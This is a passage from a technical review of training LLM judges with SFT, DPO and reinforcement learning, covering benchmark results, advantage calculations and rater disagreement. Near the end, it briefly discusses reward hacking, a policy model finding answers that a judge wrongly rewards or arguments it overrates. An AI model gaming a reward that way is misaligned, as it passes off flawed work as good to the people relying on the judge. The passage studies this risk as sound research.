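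SFR-Judge is the largest example of DPO in judging. Wang and colleagues at Salesforce used 680,000 training examples, with three types of pair to teach the judges to write useful critiques, give accurate verdicts and understand what makes a response good or bad. They trained judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, and even the smallest beat GPT-4o on pairwise benchmarks.

Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator also has a version built on Llama-3.1-70B, which allows a rough comparison with SFT. The untuned model scores 84.0% on RewardBench, the Self-Taught version 90.0% and the largest SFR-Judge 92.7%. On Chat-Hard, the part with misleadingly polished answers, the two trained judges both score about 85%. SFR-Judge's lead comes mostly from the reasoning part, where it scores 97.6% against 88.4%. The training data differ so much in size and content that the choice of DPO may explain little of this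 lead. RISE-Judge matches SFR-Judge's overall score with a model half the size, trained on 40,000 examples.

### How a group of judgments becomes a training signal

Most of the RL judges here use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a variant of it. The judge writes a group of $G$ judgments of one item, and each gets a reward, in the simplest case $R_i = 1$ for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The training signal for judgment $i$ is its *advantage*,

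$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in a judgment with a positive advantage and lowers it in a judgment with a negative one.

The rarer outcome in a group of judgments always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. Suppose six of eight judgments are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones has −0.38.

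If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero as well, so developers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The judge then learns nothing from the item, because the group contains no better or worse judgment to compare with the others. If each judgment is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

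| Chance that one judgment is right | 5 judgments | 20 judgments | 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 77% | 36% | 19% |
| 10% or 90% | 59% | 12% | 3% |
| 20% or 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Like rejection sampling, RL therefore gets no signal from very hard items. It also gets none from very easy ones, on which SFT would continue to train. Items on which the judge's verdicts are split almost always produce a signal, whether they are hard or truly doubtful. On a doubtful item, that signal pushes the judge towards whichever verdict the dataset records.

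It might seem obvious that RL learns more than rejection sampling because it also penalises wrong judgments. On average, though, the two push in the same direction if the samples come from the current judge. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of judgment $y$ on item $x$. Training only on right judgments gives an average push of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla p.$$

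The probabilities of all possible judgments add up to one, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)] = 0$. Subtracting the average reward therefore leaves the result unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - p)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla p.$$

SFT and GRPO both move the judge in the direction that most increases its chance $p$ of a right verdict on each item, but they weight the items differently. With one right judgment per surviving item, SFT scales the update by $1/p$, while GRPO with a large group scales it by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

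SFT's training signal is also noisier, because it reinforces text that has nothing to do with the verdict. If all eight judgments in the example open with the same sentence, SFT on the six right ones makes that sentence more likely. In GRPO, the six updates weighted 0.58 and the two weighted −1.73 cancel for that sentence, leaving only the parts where right and wrong judgments differ. SFT also usually makes several passes over a fixed set of samples, which gradually stop resembling what the judge would write, whereas RL draws new ones throughout training.

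This may be why training on its own right judgments didn't improve Mahan and colleagues' SFT judge but did improve FARE, which was trained on millions of items with fresh samples in every batch. If so, wrong judgments are useful mainly because they make learning more efficient, and a large enough supply of right ones can partly replace them.

### SFT, DPO and RL from one starting judge

In *J4R*, Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B with SFT, DPO and RL. RL scored well above the other two, but it used a version of GRPO modified to also target position bias. Ordinary GRPO scored 52.0% on JudgeBench and 41.3% on ReasoningJudgeBench, 4.9 and 3.7 points lower than the modified version. About half of RL's lead over DPO therefore came from the treatment of position bias.

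The special version puts both orders of the two answers into one group. If a judge always picks the first answer, all 16 of its judgments are right when the better answer comes first, and all 16 are wrong when it comes second. Neither order gives any signal if the two are treated as separate groups. In a combined group of 32, the right judgments get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, so training discourages the judge from picking the first answer when it is worse. Xu and colleagues add this combined advantage to the ordinary one for each order. Using the combined advantage alone produced almost no improvement.

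Consistency rose and fell with accuracy. CompassJudger chose the same answer in both orders for 68.6% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs. SFT lowered this to 57.1%, DPO barely changed it at 69.7%, and the two versions of GRPO raised it to 75.5% and 80.5%. Since the SFT and DPO judges learned from another model's judgments, a fairer test would train them on the judgments CompassJudger wrote during RL.

The larger group seems to matter too. With 16 or 24 judgments per item, the special version scored about 41% on ReasoningJudgeBench. It reached 45.0% with 32 and did not improve further with 64.

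RL didn't improve the judge on every task. After training on mathematics and logic, its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a set of helpfulness and safety comparisons and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions, but rose from 64.2% to 66.9% on summaries. Like SFT judges, a judge trained on its own mistakes in one field can evidently get worse in another.

Voting still helped after RL. With 30 votes per item, J4R's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 56.9% to 64.9%, a larger gain than most judges get. Part of the gain comes from the scoring rule, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both response orders. A judge that is right 80% of the time in each order gets 64% of pairs right with one judgment per order, and about 80% with three votes per order.

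### Reasoning before the verdict

A different explanation for RL's advantage is that it teaches judges to reason, which ordinary SFT on verdicts or copied rationales may not do. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and another with RL. Both used the JudgeLM training set, in which GPT-4 scored pairs of answers. RL rewarded the judge for ranking the answers correctly, with extra credit for scores close to GPT-4's.

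On JudgeLM's own test, RL was only slightly better than SFT, with an F1 score of 84.7 against 83.1. The gap was wider on PandaLM's test, which has human labels, where RL scored 75.1 and SFT scored 68.0. The untuned model scored 59.8 there, so SFT's gains also transferred to the new test, but less than RL's.

Chen and colleagues then sorted PandaLM's test items into five kinds of request and estimated how many in each needed reasoning to judge. The gains below are F1 points over the untuned model, calculated from their scores.

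| Kind of request | Items that need reasoning | Gain from SFT | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Office work | 6.7% | 15.2 | 15.2 |

SFT helped less where more items needed reasoning ($R^2 = 0.53$), but with only five data points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in six. RL's gains over the untuned model also tend to fall as the reasoning share rises, though less steeply. There is stronger evidence that RL's lead over SFT grows with the share of reasoning items ($R^2 = 0.95$), from nothing on office work to 4.5 points on entertainment.

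However, the reasoning labels are doubtful. They come from a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as "needs reasoning". In one published example, the task is to solve a cubic equation, and the two answers given are 2 and 0. It was rated 3, with the explanation that 2 is correct. The real solution is 4, and all three human raters had called the answers a tie. A request for notes on American history was rated 7. The scale may measure how open-ended a request is more than how much reasoning is needed to judge it.

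Chen and colleagues also changed the order of the output. Their RL judge reasons before it scores, while the published example from their SFT judge gives the scores "5,5" and then explains them. An explanation that comes after the scores can't affect them. Some of RL's advantage could therefore come from reasoning first, which SFT on rationales could also teach.

Ties make up about a tenth of PandaLM's test, and a judge that scores each answer from 1 to 10 rarely produces one, which slightly complicates the scores. A separate comparison leaves ties out but doesn't include an SFT judge. In it, the RL judge scored 83.5 and the untuned model 74.5.

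Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the largest difference between SFT and RL. They trained an SFT judge and an RL judge, both built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, on six datasets where the judge looks at one image and answers a question, such as whether the image is safe or matches a description. They then tested both on MJ-Bench, where the judge has to choose between two images, a format neither had seen in training.

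| Judge | Safety, one image (trained format) | Safety, two images (new format) | Match to description, two images (new format) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| SFT | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| RL | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

(The scores are macro-F1, which gives each of the two verdicts equal weight.)

SFT produced a better safety judge than RL in the familiar format, but in the new format the SFT judge did only about as well as guessing. RL improved on the untuned model in both formats. Wu and colleagues conclude that SFT overfits to the format and that RL teaches the underlying criteria.

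The difference between their prompts may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. The SFT prompts allow only a one-word answer, with no explanation, while the RL prompts require the judge to reason first. A model trained only to give one-word answers about single images will probably struggle when the task changes, whatever loss it was trained with. The experiment needs a third judge, trained with SFT on correct judgments that include reasoning. In tasks other than judging, Lin, Sang and colleagues found that SFT could match or beat RL when the training data had worked reasoning and varied prompts, so this third judge might well close much of the gap.

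On matching images to descriptions, RL kept the judge from losing its earlier ability but raised its score only 1.2 points above the untuned model's.

### RL without SFT first

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge needs SFT at all. *Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (untuned, SFT only, RL only, and SFT followed by RL) on medical tasks, including checking lists of facts extracted from clinical trials, checking clinical calculations and marking exam questions. The researchers used a program to create the wrong answers, for instance by changing a number in a calculation, so every item had a label without new human ratings.

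SFT followed by RL did best, with an average accuracy of 81%. RL alone left the judge six points worse than the untuned model. Most of the combined method's gain came from the extraction and calculation tasks, where accuracy rose from 75% to 84%, while accuracy on exam questions rose by only two points. Invalid responses were more common after RL alone (3.6%) than after both stages (1.6%), but the difference is too small to account for the six-point drop.

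de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that RL needs a grounding in the subject first. That is plausible, but the SFT stage also brought in about 48,000 judgments from Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, so the combined judge had more to learn from. The RL stage used only five judgments per item. If the judge is right 90% of the time on an item, a group of five gives no signal 59% of the time.

J4R is a counterexample to the idea that RL alone does harm. Xu and colleagues used RL with groups of 32 to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with no training as a judge, and its average over three benchmarks rose from 35.9% to 46.0%. Starting from CompassJudger, which had already been trained as a judge, gave a higher final score of 50.4%.

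Some of the labels made by programs are also stricter than a medical reader would be. In one published pair, the answer labeled wrong uses a body weight of 52.7 kg instead of 52.35 kg, which changes the estimated kidney function from 35.33 to 35.57 mL per minute. That difference would hardly matter to a doctor, but RL gives the judge full reward for preferring the answer labeled correct and none for preferring the other.

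*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader claim that judges trained only with RL do worse than SFT-based judges of similar size. It tested published models that differ in their base models and training data, and the only RL-only judges were the two JudgeLRM models. JudgeLRM-7B scored 76.3% on RewardBench, against 88.4% for ArmoRM-8B, which the paper lists as SFT. But ArmoRM-8B is a reward model rather than a judge that writes rationales, and it scored nearly the same as JudgeLRM-7B on JudgeBench and on a multilingual benchmark.

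In the same results, JudgeLRM-7B's own starting model, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored higher than JudgeLRM-7B on RewardBench (78.8%) and JudgeBench (57.7% against 55.8%), and slightly higher on the multilingual benchmark. JudgeLRM was ahead only on RM-Bench, by less than a point. The large gain from RL on PandaLM's test evidently didn't extend to these benchmarks. Rewarding a judge for right verdicts and penalising wrong ones doesn't make it generalise if the training items are narrow.

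Qian and colleagues' own judge is more informative about SFT. They had three models judge each item separately and discuss any disagreements. If the models still disagreed, the discussion went to a final judge. The researchers kept about 8,500 transcripts that ended in the right verdict and used SFT to teach a single 14-billion-parameter model to write the whole discussion. They then trained it with RL, using separate rewards for the verdict, discussion, efficiency and format.

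| Training of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| SFT on verdicts | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| SFT on one model's rationales | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| SFT on separate judgments and a vote | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| SFT on panel discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Panel SFT, then ordinary GRPO | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Panel SFT, then their version of RL | 91.3% | 87.5% |

SFT on the discussions accounts for 11.5 of the 15.3 points gained on RM-Bench. These transcripts reach right verdicts but include wrong judgments along the way. In a published example, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours, and both answers are 16 hours. One panel member prefers the answer with the clearer working, and another points out that shirts dry at the same time, so both answers are wrong. The final verdict is a tie. Training a model to write this transcript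 exposes it to a mistaken judgment and the argument against it, without DPO or RL.

The corrections may not have made the difference, since the panel transcripts are also longer than ordinary rationales and come from several strong models. But the version with separate judgments and a vote also contained differing opinions, and it did five points worse on RM-Bench, so the discussion itself seems to have helped. This suggests that SFT lacks exposure to wrong judgments because of how developers usually build the training set, rather than because of a fixed limit of the method.

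With ordinary GRPO, the judge scored two points lower on RewardBench than with SFT alone. Qian and colleagues point out that some rewards stop being useful early. After about 50 steps, nearly every judgment in a group has the right format, so the format reward no longer distinguishes between them. Their version of GRPO normalises each reward separately and shifts weight towards those still below target. The comparison suggests that the details of RL can matter as much as the decision to use it.

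### Judging several answers from one model

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on close comparisons like those a judge makes when it supplies the reward for training another model. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote six answers to each of 650 questions, and each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. The test measures how often a judge's two verdicts on a pair disagree, so it needs no gold labels.

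| Judge | Training | Inconsistent before training | Inconsistent after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | SFT | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | SFT | 57.3% | 44.0% |
| M-Prometheus 3B | not stated | 68.7% | 49.0% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | not stated | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | RL | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | RL | 81.5% | 64.3% |

(Qian and colleagues list a larger Skywork-Critic as an SFT judge, and the 8B version presumably had the same kind of training.)

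SFT clearly improved consistency here. RL improved it for the larger JudgeLRM and made it worse for the smaller one. M-Prometheus ended up far more consistent than JudgeLRM at both sizes, though both started from the same Qwen models. Feng and colleagues attribute the smaller JudgeLRM's decline to biases in its training data, which they think a larger model can handle better. The two families differ in both data and training method, so the result doesn't show that RL is worse for consistency.

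The improvements also look less impressive when compared with flipping a coin for each verdict, which would give inconsistent results half the time. Most of the untuned models did worse than that, probably because they favoured one position, and M-Prometheus 3B only reached about the same rate after its large gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model in the study, was inconsistent on 25% of pairs. Human raters were inconsistent on 33%, though a different person judged each order. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since it could choose the worse answer in both orders every time.

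If a judge's verdict depends on the order of the two answers, a developer can run both orders and treat a disagreement as a tie. The policy then learns nothing from that pair, but it isn't pushed in the wrong direction. A stable preference for long or confident answers is more dangerous, because it remains when the answers are swapped and rewards the policy for the same fault on every question. A judge can have this preference and still pass a consistency test and score well on a benchmark.

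Training a policy on the judge's verdicts is a more direct check. The RISE-Judge paper used its judge and GPT-4o to label preferences for an internal model, then trained that model on each set of labels with DPO. The RISE-Judge labels produced the better policy. This suggests that the judge's benchmark accuracy was of some practical use, but the test compared two very different judges on a fixed set of answers. In RL, the policy keeps producing new answers, so it has many more chances to find ones the judge wrongly rewards. To test whether training on wrong judgments makes a judge harder to exploit, researchers could run RL with the SFT-only, DPO-only and combined versions of RISE-Judge and have people compare the resulting policies.

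## Putting doubtful and poor items back into the labels

DPO and RL use wrong judgments, but a developer can also keep SFT and change the training data. Park and colleagues added polished but faulty answers to a preference set. A later project trained a judge on a few hundred expert ratings of philosophical arguments, including many poor arguments, and in its best run roughly halved the judge's error on new arguments. Another trained small judges on pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they meet a criterion. Neither of these later projects used rejected judgments, so their results suggest that much of SFT's trouble with bad answers comes from the training set. Doubtful items are harder to handle because a single gold label can't record that the raters disagreed.

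### Rating critiques of philosophical arguments

Questions such as whether utilitarianism is true have no answer key, but Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can still agree on the quality of arguments about them. For example, infinite utilities are a sensible objection to utilitarianism in general but nearly irrelevant to someone who defends it only for finite cases. Their dataset, now called LMCA, contains texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques from 0 to 1. The topics include ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that people hope AI will help manage the risks of AI, and that many of the tasks involved give no practical feedback on whether the reasoning was right.

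One text in the dataset tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone with this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise is only about what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. A better critique is that the second premise is not purely factual, because calling all of her beliefs true amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

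Cooper and colleagues deliberately collected items like this. They had language models write many critiques, asked their best judge models to rate them, and favoured the critiques on which those judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. LMCA therefore has many items that a filter like Auto-J's would remove.

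The 2025 version had 951 rated critiques, about half of them written by models. The research organisation Epoch AI says the dataset now has 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, with 2,140 expert ratings. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated almost all of the 2025 version, so a judge trained on the dataset may partly learn one person's standards.

The experts also found that differences between ratings meant more near the bottom of the scale than in the middle. When they discussed a disagreement between 0.01 and 0.1, they could usually find the reason for it, but two ratings in the middle could differ by almost 0.3 for no reason anyone could name. A judge trained to reproduce one exact number would learn much of this noise.

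### Spreading the target over nearby ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on these ratings. Because the experts had written few explanations for the judge to learn from, it gives only a digit from 0 to 9. The final rating is the mean, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of digit $k$ from a single pass through the network. This needs no sampling and gives the same result every time.

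The measure of error depends on how the judge orders critiques of the same text. For two critiques with expert ratings $r_i > r_j$, the penalty is zero if the judge orders them correctly, $r_i - r_j$ if it reverses them, and half of that if it ties them. The error is the average penalty over all pairs for a text, averaged again over all texts. If three critiques of a text have expert ratings of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, swapping the top two gives an error of $0.5/3$, or about 0.167, for that text, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.1. Random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 version of the dataset.

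The untuned Qwen model did only slightly worse without a rationale. Its error was 0.1082 when it answered with only a single digit and 0.0997 when it reasoned first and the researchers averaged three attempts. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose more, from 0.0501 with reasoning to 0.0651 without.

For training, the researchers replaced the single correct digit with a bell curve over all ten. If $r$ is the expert's rating rescaled to run from 0 to 9 and $s$ is the width of the curve, the target probability for digit $k$ and the loss are

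$$q_k = \frac{e^{-(k-r)^2/2s^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-r)^2/2s^2}}, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k.$$

For an expert rating of 0.3, $r$ is 2.7. With a width of 1, chosen here for illustration, the target puts about 38% of the probability on 3, 31% on 2, 17% on 4, 9% on 1, and little on anything else, whereas ordinary SFT would put 100% on 3.

The two targets can give different gradients on each digit's raw score, which is $p_k - q_k$. If the judge gives 4 a probability of 0.3, the gradient pushing it down is 0.3 under ordinary SFT but only 0.13 under the spread-out target. If the judge instead gives 9 a probability of 0.3, the gradient is 0.3 under both. The spread-out target therefore penalizes a near miss less than a serious error. Trivedi and colleagues' two-point margin had a similar effect in DPO.

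Training on the mean alone would also tolerate near misses, but a judge could produce a mean of 4.5 by giving half its probability to 0 and half to 9.

### Results on unseen critiques

The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained for three epochs, or passes through the training set. The fine-tuned judge beat the untuned model on all five test sets and closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8. They then trained for longer on one of the five splits:

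| Test error on one split | Untuned | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Three epochs of training on 343 critiques reduced the English error by 31%. Twelve epochs reduced it by 52%, even though the researchers had set some critiques aside for validation and trained on only 262. These are large gains from very little data, and they required no wrong judgments.

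After twelve epochs, the judge reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly, which is often a sign of overfitting. The error on new critiques kept falling, but those critiques come from the same dataset. Kong and colleagues' SFT judges got worse on outside data while still improving on their own test. A test on arguments from another source would show whether twelve epochs are better than three.

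Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. The next table covers critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the poor critique | Number | Untuned model's average rating | Untuned model rates 0.9 or higher | Fine-tuned judge rates 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

A judge could reach 0% by rating everything lower. But lowering every rating by the same amount wouldn't change the order of the critiques, so it can't explain the fall in ranking error. The untuned model's leniency may also look worse here than it would elsewhere, because the dataset's builders used judge models to pick critiques that such models tend to overrate.

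The more serious worry is that the judge learned to recognise model-written prose. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well by picking up on such differences. This would be the same kind of shortcut as the one in Xu and Gao's agent logs.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested its fine-tuned judge on reworded critiques. The judge kept its advantage over the untuned model, and its ratings hardly changed. The Mandarin results are less consistent. After three epochs, the fine-tuned judge did worse than the untuned model on two of the five splits, although longer training may fix this, as it did on the split in the table.

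Rewording rules out dependence on particular phrases, but not on cues that survive a paraphrase, such as a critique's length or the kinds of objection that models tend to raise. Measuring the ranking error separately among model-written critiques would be a stronger test, because authorship could not distinguish good critiques from bad ones within that group.

The study also has no judge trained on the same ratings with an ordinary one-digit target, so the gains may come mostly from the items rather than the bell curve. Nor does it use the judge as a reward, which the researchers would like to try next. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, since training could push a model toward arguments that the judge overrates. A few hundred critiques can't include every kind of bad argument that a model would find this way.

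### Pairs that differ in one respect

A judge that scores single answers has a related problem. Its training set might contain a correct answer about tax law and an incorrect one about chemistry, which differ in so many ways that the judge can learn little from the labels about which difference matters. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a second answer to the same question.

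They train Qwen3-8B to decide whether an answer meets one criterion, such as containing no invented facts. For each training answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label but otherwise be as similar as possible. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two in both orders. If it doesn't confirm the intended labels both times, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

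The judge trains on the original single answers and on the new pairs, where it identifies which answer meets the criterion. For both kinds of example, training is SFT on a rationale followed by the correct verdict. In use, the judge grades only one answer at a time. The table gives macro-F1 scores on single answers.

| Criterion | Untuned Qwen3-8B | SFT on single answers | SFT on single answers and pairs |
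|---|---|---|---|
| AI-like writing | 64.0 | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Criminality | 67.5 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| Safety leakage | 76.4 | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool parameters | 71.6 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Correctness | 78.5 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 |

The pairs helped on all six criteria, though ordinary SFT had already provided most of the improvement. The researchers ran each finished judge ten times, which measures the randomness of its output but not the variation between training runs. The 1.0-point gain on safety leakage is no larger than the spread across the ten runs.

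The main results also don't include a judge trained on the new answers one at a time. That baseline would use the same extra material without direct comparisons, so it would show whether the pairs matter or only the additional answers do.

The design avoids OffsetBias's risk of teaching a judge to reject one model's style. The new answer always gets the opposite label, good or bad, from the original. If the original labels are fairly balanced, authorship is therefore only a weak clue to which answer is right.

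Zangooei and colleagues also compared their method with Trivedi and colleagues' approach of merging, or averaging, the weights of separately trained judges. Merging scored 86.6 on average, lower than SFT on single answers alone. The reason may be that it treats every parameter alike. Suppose a parameter's best value is $\theta_1$ for single answers and $\theta_2$ for pairs, and that $h_1$ and $h_2$ measure how steeply each loss rises away from its best value. If a share $w$ of the training examples are single answers, training on both kinds together settles at approximately

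$$\theta = \frac{w h_1 \theta_1 + (1-w) h_2 \theta_2}{w h_1 + (1-w) h_2}.$$

With $w = 0.5$, $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = 1$, the result is 0.5 if the two losses are equally steep, the same as an equal merge. If the loss for pairs is only a tenth as steep, the result is 0.09. The judge then stays close to the value that suits single answers wherever changing that value has little effect on the loss for pairs. Joint training on related pairs might therefore have given Trivedi and colleagues a stronger baseline, but their method started from two separate datasets, and earlier work found that merging works better in that case.

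The method is less suitable for doubtful items. Each criterion has a yes-or-no label, and the auditor rejects a pair if its verdict depends on the order of the answers. This check probably removes close cases more often than clear ones, much as Auto-J's filter did.

### One label, several defensible verdicts

Some of LMCA's items have no single right rating, even for one expert. In one text, the author argues that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it harms someone who would exist anyway. Many people find this view plausible, so the critique looks fairly strong at first, but a rater who counts philosophers' serious objections to the view will score it lower. Both ratings are reasonable, and Cooper and colleagues did not always agree on how to balance the view's plausibility against the objections.

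Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this condition *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may consider several ratings correct. Most labelling tasks hide this by making the rater choose one. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, which is every rating the rater considers reasonable.

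Suppose raters label a comment as toxic or not toxic, and 35% choose "toxic". Perhaps 35% accept only "toxic" and 65% accept only "not toxic". Or perhaps 20% accept only "toxic", 50% accept only "not toxic", and 30% accept both and choose at random. The forced choices are identical, but "toxic" is acceptable to 35% of raters in the first case and 50% in the second. A moderator who removes everything that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

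Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information can't in general be recovered from forced choices unless the task has a separate option for each case, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose when both labels are reasonable.

Forced choices can also lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge that agreed most closely with forced choices performed up to 31% worse in use than the one selected with response sets. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked best by the usual measure and Mistral Small ranked second worst, but Mistral Small's filtering decisions matched people's most closely.

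These figures depend partly on simulated response sets, because the human datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers assumed a chance that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over a range estimated from the judge models. When this chance was below about 20–30%, the best measure based on forced choices did almost as well as their own. The problem is therefore real in principle, but nobody will know how large it is for these tasks until people supply response sets. Finding out seems to require little extra rating, since 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct most of the error in the simulations.

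Guerdan and colleagues study how to choose a judge, but SFT trains on the same labels. If the training label is "not toxic" in both of the cases above, SFT teaches the judge to treat the two comments alike, even though a careful moderator would treat them differently.

### Judges on questions without consensus

Off-the-shelf models already tend to pick a side when they judge. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected ten sets of questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Where they had enough human answers, they generally kept only questions on which at most 70% of people agreed.

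The study tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in several roles. As answerers, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As pairwise judges, they read a short case for each side and chose the better one or declared a tie. All the models took sides much more often as pairwise judges than as answerers. When they scored each case separately, the results were more mixed, and the models gave the two sides equal scores more often on questions of linguistic inference.

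The comparison is not quite fair to the judges, because they were asked which response is more helpful, relevant, accurate and detailed. A judge may prefer one essay about live music because it is better written, without sharing its view. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges focused mainly on reasoning and presentation. When GPT-4o judged one-word answers instead of full arguments, it became extremely neutral.

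For some datasets, the researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with the distribution of human answers. The more decisive judges matched it less well. This is almost inevitable, since a judge that always picks the same side can't match a population that is nearly split. But it matters for training because SFT passes a teacher's one-sidedness on to the new judge.

Neutrality isn't always the right goal. Countries have different laws on alcohol, for example, and a developer may want a judge to apply the local law. The developer should then state that law in the instructions, which makes a doubtful item clear.

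### An item that splits raters 60 to 40

Suppose that 60% of competent raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and that the judge gives A a probability of $p$ as a bare verdict. If the gold label is the majority choice, the SFT loss is $-\log p$, which keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1. If the target is the full split, the loss is

$$L = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p),$$

and its gradient on the difference between the two raw scores is $p - 0.6$. Training raises $p$ when it is below 0.6 and lowers it when it is above.

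| Judge's probability for A | Loss with majority label | Gradient | Loss with full split | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.78 | +0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.85 | +0.39 |

At 0.99, the judge looks nearly perfect when scored against the majority label, but its loss on the full split is almost three times the lowest possible. Both cases use SFT and differ only in the label.

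In practice, a judge sees many such items and can't memorise them all. If one randomly chosen rater labels each item, about 60% of the labels will be A and 40% B, so the judge still learns a probability of about 0.6. If five raters vote on each label, A wins 68% of the time, and with 100 raters it wins about 98% of the time. Adding raters but keeping only the majority vote therefore makes the judge more overconfident on divided items. Using all the ratings as the target would prevent this.

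The bell curve in the conceptual judge's training represents uncertainty around one number, so it doesn't solve this problem. If one expert rates a critique 0.1 and another rates it 0.9, a curve centred on their average would put most of the probability on 4 and 5, which neither expert would choose. A target made from the two ratings would have two peaks. The judge would also need to output something other than the mean, because the mean of this distribution would look the same as a firm rating of "mediocre".

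Voting can't recover the disagreement among raters that a doubtful gold label leaves out. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and a judge has correctly learned to choose A with probability 0.6. A single sampled verdict matches a randomly chosen rater 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). The majority of 25 verdicts is A about 85% of the time and matches the rater 57% of the time. With very many votes, the verdict is almost always A and matches about 60% of the time, which is the best any single verdict can do, but it discards the judge's correct estimate of the split.

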